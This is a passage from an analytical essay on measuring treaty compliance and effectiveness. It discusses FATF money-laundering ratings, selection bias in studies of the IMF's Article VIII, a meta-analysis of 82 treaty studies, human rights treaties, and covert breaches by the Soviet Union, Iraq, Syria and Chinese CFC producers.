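The worldwide average fell from 30% in 2021 to 28% in 2024, which the same institute interprets as a decline in effectiveness. The average fell because FATF and its regional partners evaluated weaker countries later, and the drop is no evidence that any country got worse. Over that period, the number of evaluated jurisdictions grew from 115 to 178. If the first 115 kept their old scores, as the rules imply, the 63 added later must have averaged about 24%.

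These percentages are average scores, so they are not an update of FATF's 21%. If a low rating counts as 0, moderate as a third, substantial as two-thirds and high as 1, a country rated moderate on all 11 outcomes would score 33% without passing any of them.

### Türkiye's two scores

FATF evaluated Türkiye in 2019 and again in 2026, with several updates to the technical ratings in between.

| | 2019 | 2023 update | 2026 |
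|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations passed, out of 40 | 28 | 39 | 38 |
| Outcomes passed, out of 11 | 2 | Not re-rated | 3 |

By FATF (2026)'s ratings, Türkiye now passes 95% of the tests of law and 27% of the tests of practice. Its ratings for practice have also improved since 2019. FATF's *Turkey's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2019) rated two outcomes low, both concerning terrorist and weapons financing, and these have since risen to moderate. The rating for the use of financial intelligence rose from moderate to substantial.

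The findings behind Türkiye's FATF ratings include facts about practice that its statutes would not show. Mondaq's *Türkiye’s FATF 5th Round Mutual Evaluation Report Published* (2026) reports that the financial intelligence unit can search more than 300 databases and that other authorities use its work. It also reports that supervision of lawyers and notaries is limited, and that officials do not systematically check whether the person a company names as its owner really is the owner. The Tribune's *FATF says Türkiye strengthens illicit finance defences* reports more than 10,000 money-laundering prosecutions in five years, a backlog of over 7,000 cases, and confiscations that remain modest for a country with Türkiye's risks.

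The finance ministry was more positive, saying the evaluation confirmed that Türkiye had no strategic deficiencies and faced no risk of returning to FATF's public list of countries under increased monitoring, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ministry rules out gray-list risk after FATF review*. The ministry may be right about the list, but a country can stay off it while still needing major improvements in eight of 11 areas.

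In results that FATF published the same month, Canada scored lower than Türkiye on its laws but higher on practice, so neither score should be used in place of the other. Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) reports that Canada was only partially compliant with four Recommendations, so it passed 36, two fewer than Türkiye. It passed six of the 11 outcomes, twice as many as Türkiye.

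### Preparing for the evaluators

FATF complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach, adopting laws without attending to results. This can happen with its requirement that each country assess its money-laundering risks and then direct its police and supervisors towards the worst of them. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had finished their assessment in the year before the evaluators arrived, and a third of those had finished less than six months before. Their police and supervisors therefore had hardly any time to act on it before the visit. The evaluators noticed the problem, and their ratings reflected it. Among jurisdictions outside FATF's own membership, 69% passed on the legal framework for assessing risk, but 19% passed on understanding the risks and acting on them.

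The prospect of a visit may prompt a government to finish a neglected task, so late preparation is not necessarily cynical. Australia extended its law to lawyers, accountants and estate agents in November 2024, ahead of its 2026 evaluation. Legal 500's *Out Of The Grey* (2026) expects the change to close long-standing legal gaps. It considers Australia unlikely to be able to demonstrate effectiveness, however, because businesses have had so little time. Businesses can keep using the old procedures for identifying new customers until 31 March 2029, so evaluators in 2026 would see little change in those procedures.

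FATF has revised its method for the current round, partly to deal with these problems. Evaluations now follow a six-year cycle, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF sets out procedures for mutual evaluations follow up and ICRG*, whereas Canada waited ten years for its latest one. Evaluators concentrate on the areas where a country's risks are greatest, and FATF (2026) says the new assessments put more emphasis on results. Each country also receives a list of key actions with deadlines. Türkiye and Canada both have three years to complete theirs.

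The new method also reorganizes two of the outcomes. Previously, one covered supervision and the other covered precautions by private businesses, each across all sectors. Now one covers both subjects for financial firms and crypto-asset providers, and the other covers both for all other sectors. This should stop well-run banks from masking poor supervision of lawyers, but it means that Türkiye's 2019 and 2026 ratings on those two outcomes measure different things.

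A shorter cycle leaves less time for practice to lapse between visits. Member governments still supply the experts who carry out the evaluations, and their delegates still discuss and adopt the final report, knowing that their own countries will be evaluated in turn. That could make them lenient, but the system has not been very lenient so far, with countries failing on four-fifths of the effectiveness ratings.

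### An index from outside government

FATF's assessments are hard to check against the amount of money laundered in each country, because criminals hide it and no agency can count it directly. Confiscations are a poor substitute, since a rise in the amount seized may mean that the police are working harder or that there is more to seize.

A common criticism of FATF's ratings is that many countries with good marks for both law and practice are favourite places to hide and spend dirty money. The Basel AML Index, a yearly ranking of 177 jurisdictions from the non-profit Basel Institute, helps address this by measuring vulnerability to money laundering instead. It combines 17 indicators, including press freedom, corruption and financial secrecy.

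The index is not fully independent of governments. FATF's ratings make up 35% of the score, and some other indicators rest on people's perceptions (Boguslavska 2025, *Basel AML Index 2025*). A government can therefore improve its place in the index by improving its technical ratings. The centre that produces the index receives core funding from Jersey, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, several of which are financial centres. Nothing suggests that this funding has affected the scores, and an outside panel reviews the method every year.

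### Health ministries that grade themselves

The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement revised in 2005, require nearly every country to maintain the means to detect, report and contain disease outbreaks. Governments report to the World Health Organization every year on how well they meet this requirement. In the questionnaire introduced in 2018, the health ministry chooses one of five levels for each item, and each level is worth 20 points out of 100. A ministry that rates itself one level too high on every item can raise its score from 60 to 80.

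Since 2016, countries have also been able to invite a Joint External Evaluation. The government first rates itself, then a team of foreign experts visits, questions officials and agrees a set of ratings with them. *Is countries' transparency associated with gaps between countries' self and external evaluations for IHR core capacity?* (Tsai and Turbat, 2020) found that the external scores were lower on average than the self-assessments, as one would expect. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because the questions in the two exercises are not identical. The comparison also leaves out governments that never invited a team, whose self-assessments may be the most generous. The external scores may also be somewhat high, because the experts agree them with officials.

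Haider and colleagues (2020) compared countries' external evaluation scores, and their places in the independent Global Health Security Index, with how soon each country detected COVID-19 and how many deaths it reported. Neither set of scores had a useful correlation with these outcomes. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), a study of 177 countries, likewise found no meaningful association between preparedness indices and infection or fatality rates. It did find fewer infections in countries whose people trusted the government and one another, but the preparedness scores were not designed to measure trust.

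However, reported deaths are a doubtful measure. A country with good laboratories detects more of its COVID-19 deaths, and rich countries, which tend to score well on the Global Health Security Index, also have older populations. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) addressed both problems by using excess mortality, the number of deaths above what would normally be expected, and adjusting for age. After these adjustments, countries with higher scores had lower mortality. The United States, which ranked first in 2019, remained a clear exception.

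The early conclusion that preparedness scores were worthless was probably too harsh. But the later result concerns an index compiled by outsiders, so it does not show that the self-assessments are useful. A government can also have capacities such as laboratories and emergency plans and still decide not to use them, or use them late.

### When the monitors become stricter

Scores can also be misleading when assessors change their standards. Türkiye passed 39 FATF Recommendations in 2023 and 38 in 2026, but its laws may not have become weaker. FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* notes that evaluations under the new method test countries against updated standards.

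Scholars usually score governments on torture, political imprisonment and killings by reading the yearly reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. These scores showed little improvement over several decades. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (2014) that, over the same period, monitors had begun to look harder for abuse, look in more places and count more acts as abuse. If a country's police torture 1,000 people in one year and monitors learn of 30% of the cases, the reports describe 300. If the police torture 500 people 25 years later and monitors learn of 60%, the reports again describe 300, and a scholar who relies on them will conclude that nothing has changed.

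To correct for this, Fariss built a statistical model that allows the standard behind the yearly reports to change over time. Such a model needs a measure whose standard stays fixed, to distinguish stricter monitoring from worse government conduct. Fariss used records of genocide and other mass killings, which researchers compile and revise long after the event. In the resulting estimates, respect for human rights had improved markedly since about the 1980s.

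Cingranelli and Filippov (2018) replied in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* that the anchor was producing the result. They replaced the data on torture, imprisonment and other lesser abuses with random numbers, ran the model again and got the same upward trend. When they let all the indicators influence the scores in a similar way, the improvement disappeared. Fariss replied again, rejecting their alternative and maintaining that practices had improved.

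The experiment with random numbers is hard to dismiss, and it suggests that the trend mostly reflects the growing rarity of mass killing. That is a real improvement, but it is little evidence of how police treat detainees. Still, Cingranelli and Filippov do not show that the monitors' standards stayed the same, and if the standards changed, the uncorrected scores are wrong too. This matters for anyone who uses such scores to estimate a treaty's effect, because if monitors become stricter, a successful treaty can appear to have achieved nothing.

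### What a usable measure needs

For the power presses, a usable measure would need a legal score, a practice score and data from a source the government does not control. The legal score would compare the statute with the directive provision by provision, which would reveal the exemption for small firms. For the practice score, assessors would visit randomly chosen workshops unannounced, since the ministry could not prepare all 5,000 for inspection. A sample of 100 is enough to estimate the share of guarded presses to within about ten percentage points. Hospitals or insurers could provide the outside data by counting hand injuries. If most presses had guards but injuries had not fallen, the assessors might ask whether owners were switching the guards off after the visits.

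Legal and practice scores should be reported separately. Türkiye scored 95% for law and 27% for practice, and the average of 61% hides that gap. Assessors should also keep their notes and photographs, so that a later team using a stricter standard can rescore the old evidence by that standard before judging whether the country has improved or declined.

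## What studies across many treaties find

Even a reliable score for practice doesn't show what a treaty has changed. If 90% of power presses have guards in the countries that joined a treaty and 50% do elsewhere, the treaty may have caused the difference, or countries that already guarded their presses may have been more willing to join. Researchers call the second possibility selection bias, and much of the disagreement about whether treaties work concerns how to remove it.

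### A treaty that changes nothing

Suppose 100 countries can join a treaty on safety guards for machine presses. In 50 of them, the labour ministry cares about safety and 80% of presses have guards. In the other 50, the ministry does not care about safety and 30% of presses have guards. Joining the treaty does not change these percentages, but 40 countries from the first group join and only 10 from the second.

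| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Careful countries | 40 countries, 80% guarded | 10 countries, 80% guarded |
| Careless countries | 10 countries, 30% guarded | 40 countries, 30% guarded |
| Average | 70% guarded | 40% guarded |

The treaty appears to make members 30 points better, though it did nothing. A researcher who knew which ministries were careful could compare members with non-members within each row and find the true effect, zero. But no database records how careful a ministry is. She might use its spending on inspectors as a proxy, but this would remove only the part of the bias that spending captures.

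The bias can also make a useful treaty look harmful. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) imagines a drug trial in which people decide for themselves whether to take the drug. Only the sick take it, so they may still be less healthy than the others afterwards, even if it helped them. Medical researchers avoid this problem by assigning patients at random, but nobody can assign countries to treaties. Similarly, if repressive governments join a human rights treaty to quieten their critics, its members may look worse than non-members even if the treaty helps.

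### The IMF's rule on payments

The best-documented dispute about selection concerns Article VIII of the founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments short of foreign currency. A government that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports and interest. For example, if a local firm owes a foreign supplier dollars, the government must let it obtain them. Acceptance is voluntary but permanent, and a member that has not accepted can keep its old restrictions for an unlimited "transitional" period.

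Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that accepting the IMF's Article VIII rule against restricting current payments changes what governments do. The IMF seldom punishes a country for breaking the rule, but a government that breaks a public legal promise damages its reputation with traders and investors, who can take their business elsewhere. After allowing for economic conditions, she found that countries bound by Article VIII were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. They also complied more when other countries in their region did.

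von Stein reanalysed her data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations, and the others in 76%. But much of the improvement came before the legal commitment. Among countries that later signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the last four years before signature. The Fund usually pressed a member to lift its restrictions first and urged it to sign only afterwards. Countries that would eventually sign also restricted less than those that never did, even long before they signed.

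To correct for this, von Stein modeled the decisions to sign and to restrict payments together, and allowed their unmeasured causes, such as a government's belief in open markets, to be correlated. For signatories the correlation was −0.53, so unmeasured factors that made a country more likely to sign also made it less likely to restrict payments. She then calculated how an average non-signatory would have behaved with and without the commitment. The commitment would have reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after the country had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. She concluded that Article VIII mostly screens countries, admitting governments that would have avoided restrictions anyway.

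Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government may sign because it expects to comply, and its promise may then make it try harder to avoid restrictions in a crisis it did not foresee. They also argued that when a government lifts restrictions in order to sign, this is an effect of the treaty, whereas von Stein's account treats it as evidence against such an effect.

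Their statistical objection is more damaging. They changed one assumption at a time to see which ones had lowered the estimate.

| Method | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|
| Signatories against non-signatories, no adjustment | 50 points |
| Simmons's original model | up to 27 points |
| The same model, with von Stein's way of allowing for time since the last restriction | 12 points |
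| von Stein's model with the correction for selection switched off | 16 points |
| von Stein's full model | 13 points |
| Matching similar countries (Simmons and Hopkins) | 24 points |

Removing von Stein's correction for unmeasured selection raises her estimate by only about three points, so such selection explains little of the difference between the estimates of 13 and 27 points. Most of the difference comes from how each model accounts for the time since a country last restricted payments. Simmons and Hopkins consider both methods reasonable, but the choice between them halves the estimated effect. They also showed that one variable in von Stein's model predicts signature almost perfectly, which makes the model's estimates unreliable.

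Simmons and Hopkins studied 66 countries over six-year windows, with signatories signing in the fifth year. Where they could, they paired each signatory with a country that had not signed but had restricted payments equally often in the previous four years and seemed equally likely to sign. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1).

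That range is wide, and the matched countries were unusual. Between 19 and 24 of the 66 signatories had no adequate match, depending on how the researchers filled in missing data. In one matched sample, 66% of the future signatories still restricted payments the year before they signed, a much higher share than von Stein found among future signatories generally. Since the Fund has generally not let members sign while restricting payments, these governments had to stop at about the time they signed. Two otherwise similar governments could therefore differ in whether they signed because only one had decided to stop. Matching on past behaviour can't separate the effect of that decision from the effect of the signature.

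Neither side has shown that the Article VIII commitment has no effect. Even on the smallest estimate that Simmons and Hopkins accept, it lowers the chance of renewed restrictions from 24% to 11% in the year after a country lifts them. But the effect may not last through a change of government. In a later study, Warren and two co-authors found that a shift in the governing party's orientation, to the left or right, affected whether a country complied.

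### Combining 82 studies

Researchers disagree about even one article of one treaty, but pooling many studies might show whether a pattern holds more widely. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects with numbers. Co-author Mathieu Poirier, interviewed in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, said only 82 of them reported their results in enough detail to combine. These supplied 199 estimates for 53 treaties.

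Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. In the other five areas (environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security), the pooled estimates showed no measurable effect in the intended direction. Poirier and Hoffman also report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that GATT, the postwar trade treaty, had two of the largest beneficial effects on social and civil liberties outcomes. It was associated with less child labour and easier migration to new member countries.

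The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results. The studies associated it with worse human rights practices, more child labour and no improvement in health. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

This result needs particular caution because by 2001 the convention had 191 parties, almost every country in the world. With few non-members for comparison, researchers had to rely mainly on comparing countries before and after ratification, or early joiners with late ones. Anything else that changed as countries joined in the 1990s, such as an economic crisis or a civil war, could look like an effect of the convention. Some of the evidence also came from Amnesty International's reports, whose standards may have become stricter over time, as Fariss argued.

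Hoffman and colleagues also compared ways of holding governments to account. Outside trade and finance, treaties that provided for enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, tended to have better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. They stop short of saying that enforcement works, calling it the only design choice with the "potential" to make these treaties more effective.

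The finding only partly supports Downs and colleagues against the managerial school, because negotiators do not add enforcement clauses at random. Governments may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, in which case the clause is a sign of a serious agreement and not the cause of the better result. Or they may insist on penalties when a treaty requires a lot of them, which would make enforcement look less useful than it is. Strong enforcement is also rare in some of these fields. The committees that monitor the main human rights treaties, for example, cannot impose penalties, so the evidence for the comparison has to come from other kinds of treaty.

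Trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement clauses, but the review counted only consequences that a court, committee or other legal authority could impose. A country that raises its tariffs may face higher tariffs abroad even if no authority orders them, and in Simmons's account of Article VIII, investors do the punishing. A government that tortures prisoners usually faces less retaliation from its trading partners. Trade and finance treaties may therefore have enforcement that the review did not record, so the finding may not contradict Downs and colleagues.

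### What the pooled figures leave out

To combine effects on child labour, trade and torture, which have no common unit, Hoffman and colleagues converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty). If one treaty reduces child labour by 10 percentage points with a standard error of 5, and another reduces it by 1 point with a standard error of 0.5, both have a Z-statistic of 2, although the first effect is ten times as large. The pooled figures therefore show how clearly treaties had an effect in the intended direction, but give little indication of whether the effect was large enough to matter.

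For the same reason, poor data can make a successful treaty look ineffective. If officials count working children badly and the standard error on the first treaty rises from 5 to 10, its Z-statistic falls from 2 to 1, below the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the advantage of trade treaties may come from better data, since customs offices count imports much more precisely than anyone counts torture victims. But better data alone would not explain the harmful effects that some studies found for other kinds of treaties.

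The 53 treaties are also a tiny fraction of the more than 250,000 that exist. Researchers tend to study well-known treaties with many members and yearly data, so the results may not apply to, for example, an agreement between four countries on a shared river. The review's original plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had a narrower subject than treaties in general, but defined it broadly enough to include economic growth and trade flows.

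The plan does make the main results more credible, because it set out the comparisons between policy areas, enforcement mechanisms and numbers of countries involved before the results were known. But the plan listed "naming and shaming" alongside fines as an example of enforcement, whereas the later summary refers to sanctions and expulsion and treats transparency separately. The finding on enforcement therefore cannot be assumed to cover public criticism.

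Hoffman's team judged only two of the 82 studies to be at serious risk of bias. This seems generous given the Article VIII dispute, in which careful researchers found effects of 12 and 27 points from the same data. If studies in a field share a source of bias, pooling them makes the biased answer look more certain.

Treaties that few countries negotiated had larger effects, perhaps because each additional government asks for weaker terms, though other explanations are possible. Treaties from economic forums such as the World Trade Organization and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies and human rights bodies did not. This difference between forums may partly reflect the difference between trade treaties and all others.

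Studies also found larger effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty. In a summary for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman reported much smaller effects from ratification and none from the date a treaty entered into force. He and his colleagues conclude that treaties work mainly through the attention and persuasion surrounding negotiations, and less through law.

The timing of an improvement does not show whether the treaty caused it. Suppose a country has 1,000 unguarded presses when it signs, fits guards to 400 of them to prepare for ratification, and leaves the rest unguarded. A study that starts at signature finds 400 newly guarded presses, while one that starts at ratification finds no improvement. The government may have acted because it expected to be legally bound, in which case the treaty's legal effect began before ratification. It may equally have planned to fit the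 guards anyway and signed because the treaty would require little further change, as von Stein argued about the IMF.

### Human rights treaties and the people who use them

Human rights treaties are the hardest test of whether governments keep their commitments, because a government that breaks one mostly harms its own people and gives other governments little reason to retaliate. Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) compared ratification with practice in 166 countries over nearly forty years. Countries that had ratified generally had better records than those that had not, but when Hathaway controlled for other influences on their conduct, ratification was often associated with worse ratings.

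Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) argue in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* that many governments ratify human rights treaties as window dressing, because ratifying brings approval and the treaties have weak means of checking what governments do. Ratification may also make repression easier, because a government that has just accepted a treaty can present itself as respectable, and other governments then find it harder to press for more. This would be an extreme form of decoupling, since the formal commitment would help protect the conduct it forbids.

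Guatemala accepted its first global human rights treaty in 1982, at a time of widespread political killings, and had ratified all six of the main ones by 1992. Violations reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. Iraq had ratified five of the six by 1994, when Amnesty International described repression there as extreme and systematic. These cases show that a government can ratify treaties without changing its conduct. They don't show that ratification made anything worse, because violations may have had other causes, such as the civil war in Guatemala, which lasted until 1996.

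Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also think the treaties can help indirectly, which they call the "paradox of empty promises". Even a promise that a government never meant to keep gives campaigners a standard to hold it to, and gives international organisations a reason to support them. In their statistical analysis of killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment from 1976 to 1999, ratification alone did not bring better practice and sometimes accompanied worse practice, while links to international civil society were associated with improvement.

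Over those years, the average country ratified a growing share of the available treaties, while monitors reported a growing share of countries as repressive. Stricter monitoring could produce the second trend without any increase in abuse, so this part of their starting evidence is weaker than it looks. The argument about campaigners is less exposed to this problem because it depends on differences between countries as well as on the worldwide trend. But campaigners may be freer to organise where a government is already becoming less repressive, so selection bias can affect this half of the argument too.

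Beth Simmons (2009) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*. She found that treaties improved practice where courts and civic groups could use them, especially in countries that were neither stable democracies nor firm dictatorships. Stable democracies already protect most of the treaty's rights in national law. Under a dictatorship, a prisoner who cites the treaty in court is unlikely to find an independent judge. In countries between these extremes, people have reason to invoke the treaty and some chance of success.

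This may explain why studies that average over all countries find little effect. If a treaty improves practice by 9 points in a third of its members and has no effect in the rest, the average improvement is 3 points, which a study with noisy data could easily miss. Hoffman and colleagues' null result for human rights is therefore compatible with real gains in some countries, though it is harder to reconcile with the idea that ratification by itself usually changes a government's conduct.

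### Environmental treaties and national laws

Researchers can test whether environmental treaties affect legislation before testing whether they affect pollution. In *When Do International Treaties Matter for Domestic Environmental Legislation?*, Brandi, Blümer and Morin (2019) found that trade agreements with environmental provisions were associated with more domestic environmental legislation, particularly in developing countries.

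A country may pass these laws because a trading partner demands them, or it may accept the environmental provisions because it already planned to pass them. In either case, the study counts laws and does not measure whether anyone enforces them. Practice may lag far behind the law, as with money-laundering controls, so an environmental treaty could have a clear effect on legislation without reducing river pollution.

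Hoffman and colleagues found no measurable effect in this field, which is consistent with that possibility but doesn't test it, because they did not follow each treaty from national law to enforcement. In a *Nature* commentary, Kim and Bridgewater go further and argue that most global environmental treaties have been ineffective, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*. They describe institutions whose activity keeps growing without progress, and propose a permanent body of independent experts with a mandate from governments. They argue for reform but give no new estimate of what the treaties have achieved. To produce one, researchers would need to record when each country passed its law, how often inspectors enforced it and how much pollution followed, then compare these figures with those of similar countries outside the treaty.

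## Violations by states that remain treaty members

Individual cases can show how a serious breach stays hidden and what the other members do when they learn of it, which averages across many treaties cannot. The Soviet Union, Iraq and Syria all remained members of treaties that prohibited the weapons programmes they were running. China stayed in the Montreal Protocol while factories on its territory apparently made a gas that it had agreed to phase out.

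| Breach | Who broke the rule | What outsiders could check | What exposed it | Time to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | The government | Nothing without an invitation | Defectors | 14 years from the treaty's entry into force to the first defector |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | The government | Mainly sites that Iraq had declared | Inspections imposed after a lost war | About 10 years |
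| Syria's chemical weapons | The government | Declared sites, samples and documents | Early doubts, then a change of government | More than 12 years from joining the treaty to the main discovery |
| CFC-11 from eastern China | Firms | The air downwind | Monitoring stations abroad | About 5 years |

### The Soviet Union and a treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which entered into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the convention's records. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the convention relies on members' promises and on information they choose to share. A member that suspected another of a violation could consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

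The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme after joining the treaty. The historian Milton Leitenberg told Congress that the programme had 40 to 50 facilities under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and a new organisation called Biopreparat, which was civilian in name only (US House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014). The civilian label was useful because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents (Daley, *Proving the Negative*, 2026). A satellite photograph of the building therefore gives little evidence of what is made there.

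In 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. No other government had the right to inspect the site, and the dispute lasted until 1992, when Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible.

The first defector from Biopreparat, Vladimir Pasechnik, left in 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed a programme ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. The two governments confronted Moscow privately in May 1990, and Biopreparat helped to write the denial. The deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, told Kanatjan Alibekov, the senior Biopreparat official who brought the text to the ministry, that he knew "none of what is written here is true", according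 to a 2019 presentation from CISSM, a University of Maryland research centre. Alibekov defected in 1992.

In September 1992 Russia issued a joint statement with the United States and Britain and invited both to visit a suspected facility. An American official quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1992) said Russia had to deal with the legacy of a "20-year Soviet violation". No penalty followed, and the state that had committed the violation no longer existed. In a book summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas write that outsiders do not know what has happened inside three defence ministry facilities since 1992. It is therefore unclear whether Russia kept part of the programme.

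According to the same summary, an American disinformation campaign may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the United States had never ended its own programme. Leitenberg, drawing on interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, testified that the campaign did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. Both claims can be true, because a false belief can make a decision easier to justify without causing it. The treaty did not provide for inspections, which might have corrected the belief.

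Members later tried to add an inspection system and failed. Daley attributes this partly to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls, and partly to the difficulty of telling forbidden from permitted biology. Inspectors might therefore have missed some of the Soviet programme, though probably not all of such a large network.

### Iraq and the limits of checking declarations

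Iraq violated a treaty that did have inspections, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checked that a state's declared nuclear material was still where it should be. During the 1980s Iraq built a secret weapons programme at other sites and in other buildings at the Tuwaitha research centre, which the inspectors visited regularly. They found nothing missing because the programme used undeclared material.

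The IAEA had the right to request special inspections of undeclared sites, but it had never done so, and it had little information of its own about where to look. Iraq could have kept its nuclear programme hidden for longer if it had not invaded Kuwait. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to disclose its weapons programmes and gave inspectors access to any site. Within months, the inspectors had uncovered the main parts of the nuclear programme, and the IAEA's board found Iraq in breach.

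Iraq obstructed inspectors even though they had nearly unlimited legal access. In September 1991, its officials kept a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the team would not give up documents it had found. In 1995, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had directed weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq then handed over a large collection of papers that it had withheld through four years of inspections.

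The IAEA's members responded by strengthening its powers. In 1992 the board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections of undeclared sites and use intelligence from other governments. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement under which a state reports on much more of its nuclear industry and admits inspectors at short notice to places where it has not declared nuclear material. But each state decides whether to accept the protocol, and Iran had not accepted it by 2002, when an exiled opposition group exposed its secret nuclear work. The IAEA inspected and found violations only after that, as Wasil and colleagues describe.

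After years of sanctions, Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme and admit more inspectors. The IAEA confirmed that Iran was complying, but the United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran then began to exceed the limits.

Iraq also shows that a breach can end without anyone being able to confirm it. The government secretly destroyed many of its prohibited weapons in 1991 without keeping adequate records, so it could not later prove that they were gone. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003, partly on the grounds that Iraq still had such weapons, but found no stockpiles.

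### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, less than four weeks after rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed more than 1,100 people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. A new member must declare its entire chemical weapons programme, and the OPCW, the convention's inspection body, then checks the declaration and verifies that the weapons are destroyed. Syria disclosed 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025), and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. An international operation removed the chemicals in 2014 and destroyed them.

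That operation put a large arsenal out of reach of a government fighting a civil war, so the declaration was valuable even though it was false. The OPCW began to question it in 2014. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 issues raised since then, of which Syria had settled only seven, and more than 100 undeclared locations that may have been connected with chemical weapons. Suspicion arose much sooner than in the Soviet and Iraqi cases, but proof took longer because the people who could supply it worked for the Syrian government.

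OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian forces had continued to use chemical weapons, including at Ltamenah in March 2017 and Saraqib in February 2018 (Sio 2026, *US envoy welcomes restoration of Syria's rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). In July 2020 the OPCW's governing council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the 2017 attacks, and to resolve the open issues. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021, when Syria had been a member for more than seven years, the members suspended its voting rights, the first time they had imposed that penalty. Syria still had not supplied a complete declaration when armed opponents overthrew Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024.

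The new government let inspectors in, and from March 2025 they visited more than 20 locations. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with thousands of pages of records. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to a United Nations summary of a Security Council briefing. In June Syria added a production facility, two storage facilities and the munitions to its declaration. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. It is hard to believe that a government overlooked a production facility, though Al-Bab allows that some of the original omissions may have been unintentional.

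Russia, Assad's ally, still disputes the OPCW's work. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reports that Russia's UN ambassador called the investigation politicised and said he had "reasonable doubts" about findings against the former government. The 2026 discoveries contradict the claim that Syria had declared everything, though they do not by themselves establish who ordered any particular attack.

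Syria's present difficulties stem mostly from a lack of capacity, which Chayes and Chayes identified as a cause of treaty breaches. OPCW (2025) says the country has neither the technical means nor the money to destroy what it finds. Inspectors were told of 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo that then disappeared, and the army opened an investigation. Syria's ambassador also told the UN that Israeli attacks had forced some inspection visits to be cancelled.

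In July 2026 the OPCW's council restored Syria's voting rights, as Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete a set of measures first, and in May the OPCW had reported that Syria had completed none of them. In November 2025, however, the members had relaxed this condition by allowing the council to take account of progress. Continuing to punish a new government for concealment that it was helping to uncover would have been odd, but the change let Syria regain its rights before anyone could call its declaration complete. In November 2026 Syria's state news agency SANA reported that inspectors had identified more equipment probably connected with the programme.

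Keeping Syria in the treaty had one clear advantage when its government changed. The OPCW holds that a state's obligations survive such a change, so the new leaders inherited a duty to declare and destroy the weapons, and the inspectors already had a mandate to help them.

### A banned gas from eastern China

The Montreal Protocol required countries to end production of CFCs, gases used as refrigerants and to make foam, by 2010, except for a few uses. Governments report their own production, and China reported none of the output that atmospheric measurements later revealed. One of these gases, CFC-11, has no natural source and lasts for decades, so its concentration should have fallen steadily while old foam and refrigerators leaked what they still held.

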